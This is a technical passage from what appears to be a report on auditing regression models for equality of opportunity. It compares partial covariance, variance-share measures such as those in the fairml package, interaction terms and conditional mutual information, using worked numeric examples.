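Among people in group S with outcome y, the accurate predictor averages y/2 + S/2. This is halfway between their outcome and their group's average outcome, which is 1 for S = +1 and −1 for S = −1. People with outcome 0.5 therefore get an average prediction of 0.75 if S = +1 and −0.25 if S = −1. This is the pull towards group averages described in the first section.

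The pull weakens as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose a regression that uses S makes the best possible predictions and explains a share q of the variance of outcomes within each group. If average predictions again follow straight lines, people with outcome y in a group with average outcome μ get an average prediction of

qy + (1 − q)μ.

So at any given outcome, the gap between two groups' average predictions is (1 − q) times the gap between their average outcomes. In the first section's example, a man and a woman both earn 40, and their groups average 50 and 30. With q = 0.6, the average prediction is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 50 = 44 for the man and 36 for the woman, a gap of 8. With q = 0.9, the gap would be 2. In the running example, q is one half, so the gap of 2 in average outcomes produces the gap of 1 in the table.

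The parity predictor leaves out S, although S contributes to the outcome. A person with S = +1 and the outcome 0.5 has U + ε = −0.5, while a person with S = −1 and the same outcome has U + ε = 1.5. On average, U makes up half of each sum, so their predictions average −0.25 and 0.75. Equality of opportunity only requires halving the weight on S. Removing S completely disadvantages the group with the higher outcomes.

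Ordinary accurate regression therefore tends to produce a positive φ when the higher-earning group is coded higher, whether or not anyone meant to favour a group.

### Error ratios test something else

The accurate predictor passes other tests. It satisfies sufficiency, as the previous section showed. Its error is ε for everyone, so its root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, is 1 in each group.

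Some software would therefore pass the accurate predictor on metrics named after the condition it violates. Holistic AI's *Regression*, a documentation page for a fairness library, lists three "Equality of Opportunity Metrics": the ratio of the two groups' RMSEs, the ratio of their mean absolute errors, and the difference between their correlations of prediction with outcome. The ideal values are 1, 1 and 0, and all three predictors attain them. The parity predictor's error is S + ε, so its RMSE is √2 in both groups. The equal-opportunity predictor's error is 0.5S + ε, so its RMSE is about 1.12 in both. Mean absolute errors also match between groups, because errors of +S and −S are equally large. S is constant within each group, so the correlation with the outcome is 0.71 for every predictor. None of the three metrics can distinguish φ = 0.5 from φ = 0 or φ = −0.5.

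The metrics can also indicate a problem when equality of opportunity holds. Suppose a model underestimates every income by a fifth. It predicts 0.8y for everyone, so people with the same income get the same prediction. Its average absolute error for each group is a fifth of that group's average income. If men average 50 and women average 30, the errors are 10 and 6, and their ratio is far from 1 although φ is zero.

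Chi, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression*, keep the two ideas apart. They call equal average squared error in two groups "accuracy parity", and they name equalized odds as a different definition of fairness. One of their theorems connects the two. If no outcome or prediction exceeds M in absolute value, the gap between the groups' average squared errors is at most

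8M²D + 3MG,

where D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two groups' outcome distributions give to any event, and G is the average size of the gap in mean predictions at the same outcome. Removing the prediction gaps makes G zero, but this guarantees equal errors only if the groups also have the same outcomes, so that D is zero. In the example of underestimated incomes, G is zero and D is not. The theorem sets an upper limit only, so equal errors reveal nothing about G.

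A loose verbal definition may contribute to the confusion. Del Barrio and colleagues state the condition correctly in symbols, but for classification they describe it as independence between the algorithm's error and the protected attribute. For a yes-or-no outcome, they correctly compare error rates separately among people with each outcome. If their description were applied literally to regression, the accurate predictor would satisfy it, because its error ε is independent of S. Unequal accuracy, such as forecasting one group's health spending much less reliably than another's, is also a legitimate concern, but an auditor needs a different name for it.

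### Darlington's condition and its rivals

Partial correlation entered the study of fairness through educational testing. In 1971 Richard Darlington expressed four possible definitions of a fair test as conditions on the correlation between test score and group. Hutchinson and Mitchell list them and match three to modern criteria, though the equivalence is exact only for normally distributed data. The table below states the four definitions in this report's notation, with the prediction as the test score. The last column gives the weight a at which ŷ = aS + U meets each condition.

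| Condition on r(ŷ, S) | Related modern criterion | Weight on S |
|---|---|---|
| r(y, S) / r(ŷ, y) | Sufficiency | 1 |
| r(y, S) | None | 0.71 |
| r(y, S) × r(ŷ, y) | Equality of opportunity | 0.5 |
| 0 | Statistical parity | 0 |

The third condition makes the numerator of the partial correlation zero. Darlington reached it by assuming that group membership and the outcome might both affect the score, and requiring that membership have no direct effect on it once the outcome is known. Later critics objected that the outcome in such studies is usually a proxy for ability, such as university grades four years later. Those grades cannot have affected the entrance score, so the causal reasoning does not apply, though the correlation can still be computed.

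The conditions differ most for weak tests. Suppose outcome and group have a correlation of 0.2, and the test's correlation with the outcome is 0.5. The first condition requires the test to have a correlation of 0.4 with group, the second 0.2 and the third 0.1. For a perfect test, all three would require 0.2. As the test's correlation with the outcome falls, the first condition requires a stronger correlation with group and the third a weaker one. Below 0.2, the first condition cannot be met because it requires a correlation above 1.

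Errors in estimating the outcome from the score are uncorrelated with group under the first condition. Hutchinson and Mitchell mistakenly attribute this property to the third condition alone. The errors are the residuals from regressing y on ŷ, and their covariance with S is cov(y, S) − cov(ŷ, y) cov(ŷ, S)/var(ŷ). Setting this to zero gives the first condition. Under the third, errors in estimating the score from the outcome are uncorrelated with group. The direction of the regression matters because the accurate predictor in the running example satisfies the first condition but not the third.

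According to Cole's *Bias in Selection*, Darlington rejected all four conditions, including the third. He proposed instead that an institution state openly how much it values selecting members of a particular group and add that value to the prediction. Cole remarked in a footnote that Cole's own criterion, equal selection rates among applicants who would succeed, satisfies Darlington's third condition, but the two are less closely linked than that. In the running example, count an outcome above 0 as success and a prediction above 0 as selection. The equal-opportunity predictor has a partial correlation of zero, but it selects about 81% of the successful people with S = +1 and 70% of those with S = −1. The successful people in the first group have higher outcomes on average, and a single pass mark does not record this difference.

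Test designers also applied partial correlation to single questions. They regard a question as unbiased if people of equal ability are equally likely to answer it correctly, whatever their group. This is the same conditional independence, with the answer in place of the prediction. *Identifying test items that perform differentially in population subgroups* examined verbal questions from the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study, by correlating each answer with race or sex while controlling for the total score. This method flagged the same proportions of questions as an established one that compares each group's full curve of success rates against ability.

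### Equalized correlations

Machine learning researchers arrived at the same measure for a computational reason. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) wanted to fit models that satisfy the full condition ŷ ⟂ S | y. They found that, apart from constant predictions, a linear predictor can meet this condition only for rather special distributions of the data. Even if the condition applies only to the prediction's sign and small violations are allowed, finding a nearly optimal linear predictor can take exponentially long, under an assumption from complexity theory.

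They therefore proposed a weaker condition, "equalized correlations":

cov(ŷ, S) var(y) = cov(ŷ, y) cov(y, S).

Dividing both sides by var(y) shows that this condition is zero partial covariance. For a linear predictor, the condition is a single linear equation in the coefficients, so ordinary optimisation methods can handle it.

The condition also allows a simple repair. Woodworth and colleagues prove that the best linear predictor under this constraint, judged by squared error, can be computed from the best unconstrained linear predictor, the protected attribute and a few variances and covariances. The original predictor variables are not needed. If ŷ is the unconstrained prediction and all variables have mean zero, the corrected prediction is

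ŷ − α(S − ŷ cov(y, S)/var(y)),

where

α = (cov(y, S) − cov(ŷ, y) cov(y, S)/var(y)) / (var(S) − 2 cov(y, S)²/var(y) + cov(ŷ, y) cov(y, S)²/var(y)²).

For the accurate predictor in the running example, α = (1 − 2/3)/(1 − 2/3 + 2/9) = 0.6. The corrected prediction is S + U − 0.6(S − (S + U)/3) = 0.6S + 1.2U, which is 1.2 times the equal-opportunity predictor 0.5S + U. Multiplying every prediction by 1.2 keeps the partial covariance at zero and can improve accuracy. The corrected predictor's average squared error is 0.4² + 0.2² + 1 = 1.2, compared with 1.25 for 0.5S + U and 1 for the accurate predictor. The proof relies on the restriction to linear predictors and to zero partial covariance, and does not require normally distributed data.

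### Partial and conditional covariance

Partial covariance is a single number for the whole population. The conditional covariance, cov(ŷ, S | y), is the covariance between ŷ and S among people with the same outcome y, and it can vary with y. Equality of opportunity implies that it is zero at every y.

For the accurate predictor, the gap between the groups is 1 at every outcome, but the conditional covariance still varies because the mix of groups changes with the outcome. At y = 0 the groups are equally common and the covariance is 0.5. At y = 2 about 88% of people have S = +1, and the covariance falls to 0.21. The population average of the conditional covariance is about 0.325, less than the partial covariance of 1/3.

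The partial covariance differs slightly from the average conditional covariance when the average of ŷ and the average of S, as functions of the outcome, are both curved. Subtracting the best-fitting straight line from each curve leaves a remainder, and the partial covariance equals the average conditional covariance plus the covariance of the two remainders. If either curve is a straight line, its remainder is zero and the two measures are equal. This is always true for a binary outcome, because two points always lie on a line.

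If both curves bend, the partial covariance can be nonzero even when equality of opportunity holds exactly. The previous section gave an example with outcomes 0, 1 and 2, chances of a positive prediction of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 in both groups, and outcome shares of (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) in one group and (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) in the other. If we code the first group as −1 and the second as +1, and make them equally large, then cov(ŷ, S) = 0 because parity holds. But cov(y, S) = −0.05, cov(ŷ, y) = 0.183 and var(y) = 0.6275, so the partial covariance is 0 + 0.183 × 0.05/0.6275, or about 0.015. Woodworth and colleagues remark that zero conditional covariance "generally implies" equalized correlations. That is always true for the binary outcomes they mainly consider, but with more outcome values it requires one of the two curves to be straight. The partial covariance can also be zero when there is a real dependence,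 which a later section discusses.

These complications disappear when the data are jointly normal. Both curves are then straight lines, and the conditional covariance is the same at every outcome and equals the partial covariance. Zero partial covariance therefore implies conditional independence. Woodworth and colleagues prove the corresponding equivalence for linear predictors when the predictor variables, the attribute and the outcome are jointly normal.

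Sex and race take only a few values, so they cannot be normally distributed, and the theorem does not strictly cover the most common audits. A similar result does cover them. If ŷ and y are jointly normal within each of two groups, with the same variances and covariance in both, then among people with outcome y the predictions are normal with mean constant + ψy + φS and a variance that does not depend on S. The two groups therefore have the same distribution of predictions at every outcome if and only if φ = 0. The running example meets these requirements, so φ = 0 establishes full equality of opportunity for the predictor 0.5S + U. An auditor with real data can check the requirements roughly by plotting predictions against outcomes for each group. The two clouds of points should have the same shape and tilt, with no visible bend.

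## Measuring the violation as a share of variance

A covariance has no fixed upper bound, and φ is in the units of the prediction. A measure between 0 and 1 would make it easier to compare models across datasets and to set a limit that means the same thing in each. Komiyama, Takeda and colleagues (2018), in *Nonconvex Optimization for Regression with Fairness Constraints*, proposed measuring violations of statistical parity by the share of the predictions' variance that comes from the protected attributes. Scutari and colleagues later defined a counterpart for equality of opportunity, but it is not a true share because it can exceed 1, and the software option meant to implement it computes a different ratio.

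### The parity share

Suppose the analyst in the running example observes schooling X instead of U, and X = S + U. The accurate predictor is then ŷ = X, which gives no weight to S, but its average prediction still differs by 2 between the groups. To capture this indirect dependence, Komiyama and colleagues split each input variable into a part that S predicts and a remainder.

1. Subtract the mean from every variable, and turn categorical attributes into columns of numbers.
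2. Regress each predictor on S by ordinary least squares, which picks the coefficients with the smallest total squared error and does nothing else. Keep the residuals, U. For schooling, the slope on S is 1 and the residual is X − S = U.
3. Regress y on S and U together. This gives coefficients α and β and the prediction ŷ = Sα + Uβ.
4. Split the variance of the predictions. In general, var(ŷ) = var(Sα) + var(Uβ) + 2 cov(Sα, Uβ). The residuals from step 2 have zero covariance with S, so the last term vanishes.
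5. Divide the part due to S by the total:

R²_S = var(Sα) / (var(Sα) + var(Uβ)).

To measure an existing linear model, an auditor replaces step 3 with the model's own weights on S and U. The parity share is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 for the accurate predictor, S + U; 0 for the parity predictor, U; and 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2 for the equal-opportunity predictor, 0.5S + U.

Since U is uncorrelated with S, a regression of ŷ on S alone recovers Sα. The parity share is therefore the R² of that regression, the proportion of the variance of ŷ that it explains. With a single attribute, this is the squared correlation of ŷ and S, as Komiyama and colleagues show. An outside auditor can compute the parity share from the predictions and the protected attributes without seeing the formula.

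For two groups, with a share p of the population in one of them, the parity share equals

p(1 − p) × (gap between average predictions)² / var(ŷ).

A limit of 0.05 on the parity share is less strict than it sounds. It allows a gap of 0.45 standard deviations of the predictions between groups of equal size, and 2.2 standard deviations if one group is 1% of the population. The parity share is therefore as lenient as the correlation when one group is a small minority.

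Unconstrained models can have large parity shares. In the American income survey included in the fairml package, Scutari found a share of about 0.45 with gender, age and race as the protected attributes, which means those attributes contributed nearly as much variance to the predicted incomes as all the decorrelated predictors together.

The idea of using residuals as predictors slightly predates the share. Komiyama and Shimao (2017), in *Two-stage Algorithm for Fairness-aware Machine Learning*, borrowed it from two-stage least squares, an econometric method, and predicted y from the residuals without using S again. They exempted "explanatory" predictors, which an analyst considers a legitimate reason for different predictions. Their example was a census dataset in which women work fewer hours a week than men on average. A model that equalises predicted income regardless of hours would give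 men a lower predicted income per hour, which they called reverse discrimination. The parity share has no such exemption, so if hours worked correlate with sex, it attributes the correlated part to sex.

Komiyama and Shimao proved that, under very mild assumptions, the covariance between S and the residuals tends to zero as the sample grows. Independence also requires that S shift each predictor linearly and not otherwise change its distribution. Some of their own data violate this condition. In the census data, for example, the distribution of age has a different shape for men and women. In general, a share of zero therefore makes ŷ only uncorrelated with S, although Scutari and colleagues describe it as making ŷ independent of S.

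### Why the residuals must come from ordinary least squares

Step 4 depends on U having no covariance with S. Ordinary least squares guarantees this in the data used for the regression, because if any covariance remained, a different slope could reduce the squared error. On new cases the slopes are slightly inaccurate, and Komiyama and colleagues note that the remaining correlation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size.

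Ridge regression gives no such guarantee. It adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, which pulls the coefficients towards zero and can stabilise them when the columns of S nearly duplicate one another. But a slope that is too small leaves some of S in the residual. With one attribute of variance 1, ridge multiplies the least-squares slope by n/(n + λ). If n = 100 and λ = 25, the slope of schooling on S is 0.8 instead of 1, and the residual is U + 0.2S. A model that predicts from this residual alone has α = 0, so the formula in step 5 gives a parity share of 0, although the real share is 0.04/1.04, or 3.8%.

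Scutari and colleagues pointed out that Komiyama and colleagues derived their method with ordinary least squares but used "regularised least squares regression" in their experiments. To see how much this mattered, Scutari and colleagues simulated three predictors and three protected attributes, all weakly correlated, and computed the share with and without the covariance term. At penalties that cross-validation would plausibly select, the two versions differed by 3 to 5 percent for limits of 0.01 and 0.02, and by up to 16 percent for a limit of 0.10. These are relative differences, so a nominal share of 0.10 could be off by about 0.016. Scutari and colleagues expect larger errors when the variables are more strongly correlated.

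The exact figures are uncertain because their formula for the variance of Sα + Uβ subtracts twice the covariance instead of adding it. If the simulation used the formula as printed, the errors run in the opposite direction and differ somewhat in size. This does not affect the argument against ridge residuals.

When the columns of S are nearly redundant, Scutari and colleagues recommend replacing them with a smaller set of their principal components and keeping ordinary least squares. The fairml code uses ordinary least squares for this step, in *R/two-stage-regression.R*. An auditor can also avoid the problem by regressing the final predictions on S, which captures any part of S that remains in them. In the example with λ = 25, this regression gives the correct 3.8%.

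### The opportunity share

Like the covariance of ŷ and S, the parity share ignores the outcome. For equality of opportunity, Scutari and colleagues start from the coefficients of the check regression, ψ on y and φ on S, and define

R²_EO = var(Sφ) / var(yψ + Sφ).

The numerator is the variance that S contributes to the predictions among people with the same outcome, according to the regression. The denominator is the total variance the regression explains. R²_EO is zero when φ is zero, so R²_EO and the partial covariance are both zero for the same models, those with no linear violation.

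The previous section found φ = 0.5 for the accurate predictor and φ = −0.5 for the parity predictor. The slope ψ is 0.5 for both. The numerator is then 0.25 in both cases, and the denominators follow from var(y) = 3, var(S) = 1 and cov(y, S) = 1:

- accurate predictor: var(0.5y + 0.5S) = 0.75 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.5, so R²_EO = 0.25/1.5 = 1/6
- parity predictor: var(0.5y − 0.5S) = 0.75 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.5, so R²_EO = 0.25/0.5 = 1/2

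The equal-opportunity predictor has φ = 0 and scores 0.

These two violations are equally large, with gaps of 1 and −1 at any given outcome, yet one score is three times the other. The difference comes from the term 2ψφ cov(y, S) in the denominator. The corresponding term in the parity share was zero because U is uncorrelated with S by construction, but y is correlated with S whenever groups have different average outcomes.

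So R²_EO is not a true share, because its numerator is not one of several parts that add up to its denominator, and it can exceed 1. Suppose S has twice the effect on the outcome, so that y = 2S + U + ε, and the prediction is still U. Among people with the same y and S, U averages half of y − 2S, which gives ψ = 0.5 and φ = −1. The numerator is var(−S) = 1 and the denominator is var(0.5y − S) = var(0.5U + 0.5ε) = 0.5, so the ratio is 2. With an effect of 3, the ratio would be 4.5, and it has no upper limit as the effect grows.

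When ψ is positive, the extra term enlarges the denominator and lowers the score if the model favours the group with the higher outcomes, and does the opposite if it favours the other group. Ordinary accurate regressions tend to favour the group with the higher outcomes, so R²_EO understates the violation that an auditor is most likely to meet.

Another problem is that the denominator leaves out the residual variance, so a model whose predictions have little to do with the outcome can get a high score for a trivial violation. Suppose ŷ = V + 0.01S, where V is random noise with variance 1. The predictions for the two groups differ by only 0.02 on average, but R²_EO is 1 because S is the only variable in the check regression that explains any of the variation in ŷ.

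### What fairml computes

The R package fairml includes an equality-of-opportunity measure called "eo-komiyama". In the manual for version 0.9.1, *Fair Models in Machine Learning*, Scutari (2026) describes regressing the predictions on the protected attributes and the outcome, then limiting the attributes' share of the explained variance. Scutari's earlier paper on the package defines the measure more specifically, as the proportion of variance explained by the attributes "that is not explained by the original response".

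For linear models, the source file *R/fgrrm.R* instead regresses ŷ on S and y and then calls R's anova function, which attributes to each variable the variance it explains beyond the variables entered before it. fairml enters S first, so anova attributes to S all of its association with the predictions, including the part that goes through the outcome.

For the accurate predictor, S alone explains a variance of 1, and S and y together explain 1.5, so the code returns 2/3. For the parity predictor, S alone explains nothing, so the result is 0. For the equal-opportunity predictor, S alone explains 0.25, and S and y together explain 0.75, so the result is 1/3. In general, the option returns the parity share divided by the R² of the check regression, so it is zero exactly when the parity share is zero. An analyst who used it to check equality of opportunity would pass the parity predictor, which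 violates the condition, and flag the equal-opportunity predictor, which satisfies it.

That file comes from a June 2025 documentation build. The fairml change log lists only one change for version 0.9.1, an update to how the package calls an optimisation library. The function in *R/frrm.R* (2026) still calls the same routine in the March 2026 build. Version 0.9.1 therefore presumably computes the ratio the same way.

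If the code entered y before S, it would match the description in Scutari's paper. It would then give 1/9 for the accurate predictor, 1/3 for the parity predictor and 0 for the equal-opportunity predictor. This ratio cannot exceed 1, because the variance S adds is part of the total. Users can make the change themselves, since fairml accepts a custom function as the definition of fairness. Using a custom function for R²_EO as Scutari and colleagues define it is not safe, because the package stops with an error if the function returns a value above 1.

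### Two bounded alternatives

Two standard statistics avoid these problems. Both begin with a regression of ŷ on y alone and then add S. Adding a variable cannot reduce the R² of a least-squares regression on the same data, and R² cannot exceed 1, so both statistics lie between 0 and 1.

The simpler measure is the rise in R² from adding S to a regression of the predictions on y. For the accurate predictor, y alone explains 4/(2 × 3) = 2/3 of the variance of the predictions, and y and S together explain 1.5/2 = 3/4, a rise of 1/12. For the parity predictor, R² rises by 1/6, from 1/3 to 1/2.

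The other is the squared partial correlation, which divides the rise by the share of the total variance that y leaves unexplained. This gives (1/12)/(1/3) = 0.25 for the accurate predictor and (1/6)/(2/3) = 0.25 for the parity predictor. Both values match the squares of the partial correlations in the previous section, 0.5 and −0.5.

| | Accurate, S + U | Parity, U | Equal-opportunity, 0.5S + U | U, when y = 2S + U + ε |
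|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity share, R²_S | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| R²_EO as defined | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 |
| fairml's "eo-komiyama" | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Rise in R² | 1/12 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Squared partial correlation | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.4 |

The rise in R² measures how much of all the variation in predictions goes with group membership, beyond what the outcome accounts for. The squared partial correlation leaves out the variation that the outcome accounts for, so it measures how much of the variation in predictions among people with the same outcome goes with their group. For the accurate predictor, the squared partial correlation is about a quarter.

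Whether the squared partial correlation or the rise in R² is better depends on how accurate the model is. The earlier example ŷ = y + 0.01S has a squared partial correlation of 1, but its rise in R² is about 0.00002, which describes a gap of 0.02 more fairly. For the noisy prediction V + 0.01S, both statistics are below 0.0001, whereas R²_EO is 1.

A weakness of the rise in R² is that it divides by the total variance of the predictions, which is 2 for the accurate predictor and 1 for the parity predictor. Their scores differ only for this reason, yet a person disadvantaged by a 1-unit gap loses the same amount under either predictor. Both statistics also shrink when one group is small, and neither shows which group benefits.

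An auditor should therefore report φ first, and add the rise in R² if readers need a share. The squared partial correlation is useful for comparing models whose predictions have very different variances, as long as φ appears next to it. There is little reason to report R²_EO except to compare with published results that use it. The auditor should then check whether those results come from the formula or from fairml, since the two can rank models in opposite orders.

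### Several attributes at once

Shares of variance have an advantage over covariances when there are several protected attributes. Zafar and colleagues' method limits each covariance separately, while the parity share treats the attributes jointly, because Sα sums their contributions before the variance calculation.

Separate checks can miss dependence that is spread over many attributes. If ten uncorrelated attributes each have a correlation of 0.2 with the predictions, each alone accounts for 4% of the variance, but together they account for 40%. Correlated attributes can produce a more extreme result. Let S₁ and S₂ both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and let ŷ = S₁ − S₂. The variance of ŷ is 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2, and its covariances with S₁ and S₂ are 0.1 and −0.1, so its squared correlation with each is 0.01/0.2 = 0.05. An auditor who tolerates 5% for each attribute would pass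 these predictions, even though they are computed entirely from protected attributes and have a parity share of 1.

A joint limit also constrains each attribute individually. If the parity share is at most r, each attribute's correlation with ŷ is at most √r in absolute value, which is about 0.22 for r = 0.05.

This square root is easy to overlook in fairml because the argument "unfairness" sets the limit for every method. It limits the parity share in Komiyama and colleagues' model but each correlation in Zafar and colleagues' model. With one attribute, a correlation of 0.05 corresponds to a parity share of 0.0025. When Scutari fitted both models to the income survey with the argument at 0.05, Zafar and colleagues' model explained 19% of the variance of incomes and Komiyama and colleagues' model explained 25%. Part of that difference may come from the unequal limits. In their experiments,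 Scutari and colleagues matched the models more closely by measuring the largest covariance that their other models produced and using it as the limit.

To measure departures from equality of opportunity across several attributes, the auditor regresses ŷ on y, then adds all the columns of S to the regression at once and records the rise in R². In small samples, every additional column raises R² a little by chance, so a long list of attributes needs more data.

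### Coding categories

Scutari and colleagues describe "one-hot" coding, which has a column for each of the k categories instead of the k − 1 columns used in the previous section. These columns always add up to 1, or to 0 after their means are subtracted, so one of them is redundant and the regression has no unique solution. The fairml code, in *R/preprocessing.R* (2025), avoids this by using R's standard coding, which leaves out one category as the baseline.

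In a check regression, φ for each column compares one category with the baseline, so changing the baseline changes the individual coefficients. The shares of variance stay the same, because any complete coding allows the regression to fit a separate average for each category.

Numbering the categories 1, 2 and 3 in a single column does not have this property. Suppose three equally large groups have average predictions of 0, 1 and −1, and the predictions have variance 1 within each group. The variance between the groups is 2/3, so the parity share is (2/3)/(5/3) = 0.4. A regression on the numbers 1, 2 and 3 can fit only a straight line to the three averages, so it gives a share of 0.1. Reordering the groups can change this result.

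Similarly, when age is entered as a single number, the measure captures only a steady rise or fall in predictions with age. It may completely miss a deal that is unfair to both young and old people and favours those in between, an example Komiyama and colleagues mention. Giving each of several age bands its own column would reveal this pattern. To detect a model that disadvantages older women in particular, an auditor can add columns for combinations of sex and age band.

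### Logistic, count and survival models

Variance is a less natural measure when the outcome is a category, a count or the time until an event. For such models, Scutari and colleagues replace variance with deviance, which is −2 times the logarithm of the probability (or probability density) that the model gives to the observed outcomes. A lower deviance means a better fit. If D(α, β) is the deviance of the full model, their measure is

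(D(0, β) − D(α, β)) / (D(0, 0) − D(α, β)).

The numerator is the loss of fit from setting the weights on S to zero and leaving the others unchanged. The denominator is the loss of fit from setting all the weights to zero. In a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, the measure concerns the effect of S on the odds. In a Poisson regression it concerns the effect on the expected number of events, and in Cox's survival model the effect on the risk of the event at each moment. Scutari fitted a logistic-type model to four categories of LSD use, from "never" to "within the last month". Without a fairness limit, age, gender and race accounted for about 85% of the explained deviance.

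Scutari and colleagues say this ratio becomes the parity share when the model is an ordinary linear regression. That is true for least-squares coefficients but not for others. In a linear regression, deviance amounts to squared error. The accurate predictor has an average squared error of 1, which rises to 2 without S and to 3 without S and U, so its ratio is (2 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 0.5, the same as its parity share. The equal-opportunity predictor has an average squared error of 1.25, so its ratio is (2 − 1.25)/(3 − 1.25) = 0.43, but its parity share is 0.2. The predictor 2S + U has a ratio of 0, because its error is as large with S as without it, but its parity share is 0.8.

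The deviance ratio therefore measures how much S contributes to accuracy and, unlike parity, requires the outcomes. *R/fgrrm.R* uses variances for linear models, so the discrepancy does not arise there. It also uses variances for Cox models, contrary to the paper's description. For logistic and count models it uses the deviance ratio, so a value of 0.05 does not mean "5% of the variation in predictions".

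The "eo-komiyama" option has further problems outside linear regression. It again enters S before y. For a logistic model, it first converts each predicted probability into a class, using the 0.5 cut-off set in *R/utils.R*. If everyone in one group has a predicted probability of 0.55 and everyone in the other has 0.95, this conversion removes the difference between the groups. If the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.55, it turns a small difference into complete separation. For survival models, the code uses the logarithm of each person's recorded time as the outcome, whether that time ended with the event or with the end of the study, so someone still alive after ten years counts as having survived exactly ten years.

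For yes-or-no outcomes, an auditor can avoid the cut-off by using the predicted probabilities as ŷ in the check regression, with y coded 0 and 1. The coefficient φ is then an average difference in predicted probability between people with the same outcome, and the rise in R² means the same as before. Survival data are harder to check, because the true outcome is unknown for everyone whose observation ended early.

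## Finding dependence that covariance and variance shares miss

Suppose S is −1 or +1 with equal probability, the outcome y is standard normal and independent of S, and the prediction is

ŷ = y + 0.5Sy.

At y = 2, the model predicts 3 for people with S = +1 and 1 for people with S = −1, so equality of opportunity fails. At y = −2, it predicts −3 and −1, so the gap has the opposite sign. The two gaps cancel, so the covariance, the partial covariance, φ, the partial correlation and all the shares of variance are zero.

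This model, the crossing predictor, overstates how far people with S = +1 are from the average and understates it for people with S = −1. If a lender approves everyone with a prediction above 1, it approves people with S = +1 whose outcome is above 0.67 (25% of them) and people with S = −1 whose outcome is above 2 (2% of them).

### Adding terms to the check regression

The cheapest remedy is to add the product of S and y to the check regression:

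ŷ = constant + ψy + φS + θSy + residual.

For the crossing predictor this gives ψ = 1, φ = 0 and θ = 0.5. With codes of −1 and +1, the gap in predictions at outcome y is 2(φ + θy), which here equals y.

An auditor should subtract the mean from y before multiplying, because φ now describes the gap at y = 0. If y were income in thousands of dollars with a mean of 50, the same regression on the raw incomes would give φ = −25. This corresponds to a gap of −50 between people who earn nothing, and the data may not include any such people.

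The product detects only gaps that rise or fall steadily with the outcome. For ŷ = y + 0.5S(y² − 1), one group gets higher predictions at both extremes of y and lower ones in the middle, yet φ and θ are both zero. Adding Sy² detects this pattern, but each new term detects only one more kind of curve.

Unequal spread does not affect any of these terms. Let V be standard normal noise, independent of S and y, and let ŷ = y + (1 + 0.5S)V. At every value of y, both groups have the same average prediction, but the standard deviation of the predictions is 1.5 for S = +1 and 0.5 for S = −1. To detect this difference, the auditor squares the residuals from the check regression and regresses them on y, S and Sy. The squared residuals average 2.25 in one group and 0.25 in the other, so the coefficient on S is 1. Even when averages and spreads match, the distributions of predictions can differ in shape,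 for example if one group has a few extreme overestimates and the other a few extreme underestimates.

### Plots and bands

A scatter plot of predictions against outcomes, with a colour for each group, shows all of these patterns if the sample is large enough. The crossing predictor appears as two straight lines through the origin, and unequal spread appears as a wide cloud of points overlapping a narrow one. But a plot doesn't measure the size of a violation, and small violations are hard to see.

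To measure the dependence, the auditor can sort the outcomes into bands and, within each band, compare the average, standard deviation and perhaps a few percentiles of each group's predictions. The auditor should report the gaps band by band, because gaps with opposite signs cancel in a plain average. For the crossing predictor, the average gap is 0, but the average absolute gap is 0.80.

As the first section showed, a wide band can create a gap between the groups' average predictions where no violation exists, because the groups' outcomes may differ within the band. If average predictions rise with the outcome at slope ψ, this false gap is ψ times the difference between the groups' average outcomes in the band. The equal-opportunity predictor from the running example has ψ = 0.5. Among people with outcomes between 0 and 2, the average outcome is 1 for S = +1 and 0.71 for S = −1, so the average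 predictions differ by 0.15 although the condition holds exactly. Narrowing the band to outcomes between 0.5 and 1.5 reduces the false gap to 0.04.

Halving the width therefore removed about three quarters of the error, but it also removed about half the people. In a sample of 1,000, the number of people in the band with S = −1 falls from about 111 to about 53. A better fix is to run the check regression separately inside each band. This adjusts for the remaining differences in outcome and, in this example, removes the false gap completely.

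*FairReweighing* objects that someone has to set the band boundaries and tune the number of bands by hand. This problem is worse when the attribute S is continuous, because S needs bands too. Ten bands of income and ten of age make 100 cells, many of them nearly empty.

### Guessing the group from the prediction

If equality of opportunity holds, someone who already knows a person's outcome learns nothing about that person's group from the prediction. Conditional mutual information measures how much they do learn:

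I(ŷ; S | y) = average of log [P(S | y, ŷ) / P(S | y)].

It is zero exactly when ŷ ⟂ S | y, so unlike the partial covariance it responds to every kind of violation. Steinberg and colleagues estimate it with two classifiers:

1. Train one classifier to guess S from y alone, and another to guess S from y and ŷ.
2. For each person outside the training data, take the probability that each classifier gives to the person's actual group.
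3. Divide the second classifier's probability by the first's, take the logarithm, and average over people.
4. Divide by the uncertainty about S that remains once y is known, H(S | y), which is minus the average logarithm of the first classifier's probabilities. The result normally lies between 0 and 1.

In the running example, a person with S = +1 and y = 0 might get a prediction of 1 from the accurate predictor, S + U. The probability that S = +1 is 0.5 given the outcome alone and 0.88 given both the outcome and the prediction, so this person contributes log(0.88/0.5) = 0.57. A person with S = −1 and the same outcome and prediction contributes log(0.12/0.5) = −1.43, but such people are rarer.

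With exact probabilities and natural logarithms, the average is 0.136 for both the accurate predictor and the parity predictor, which is 28% of H(S | y). It is 0 for the equal-opportunity predictor. For the crossing predictor, the outcome and prediction together determine the group, so the normalised value is 1.

Steinberg and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated cases, in which each prediction was the outcome plus random noise. The normalised estimate was −0.006 when the noise was the same for both groups, 0.89 when one group's predictions were shifted, and 0.32 when only the spread differed. The true value cannot be negative, so the −0.006 is estimation error.

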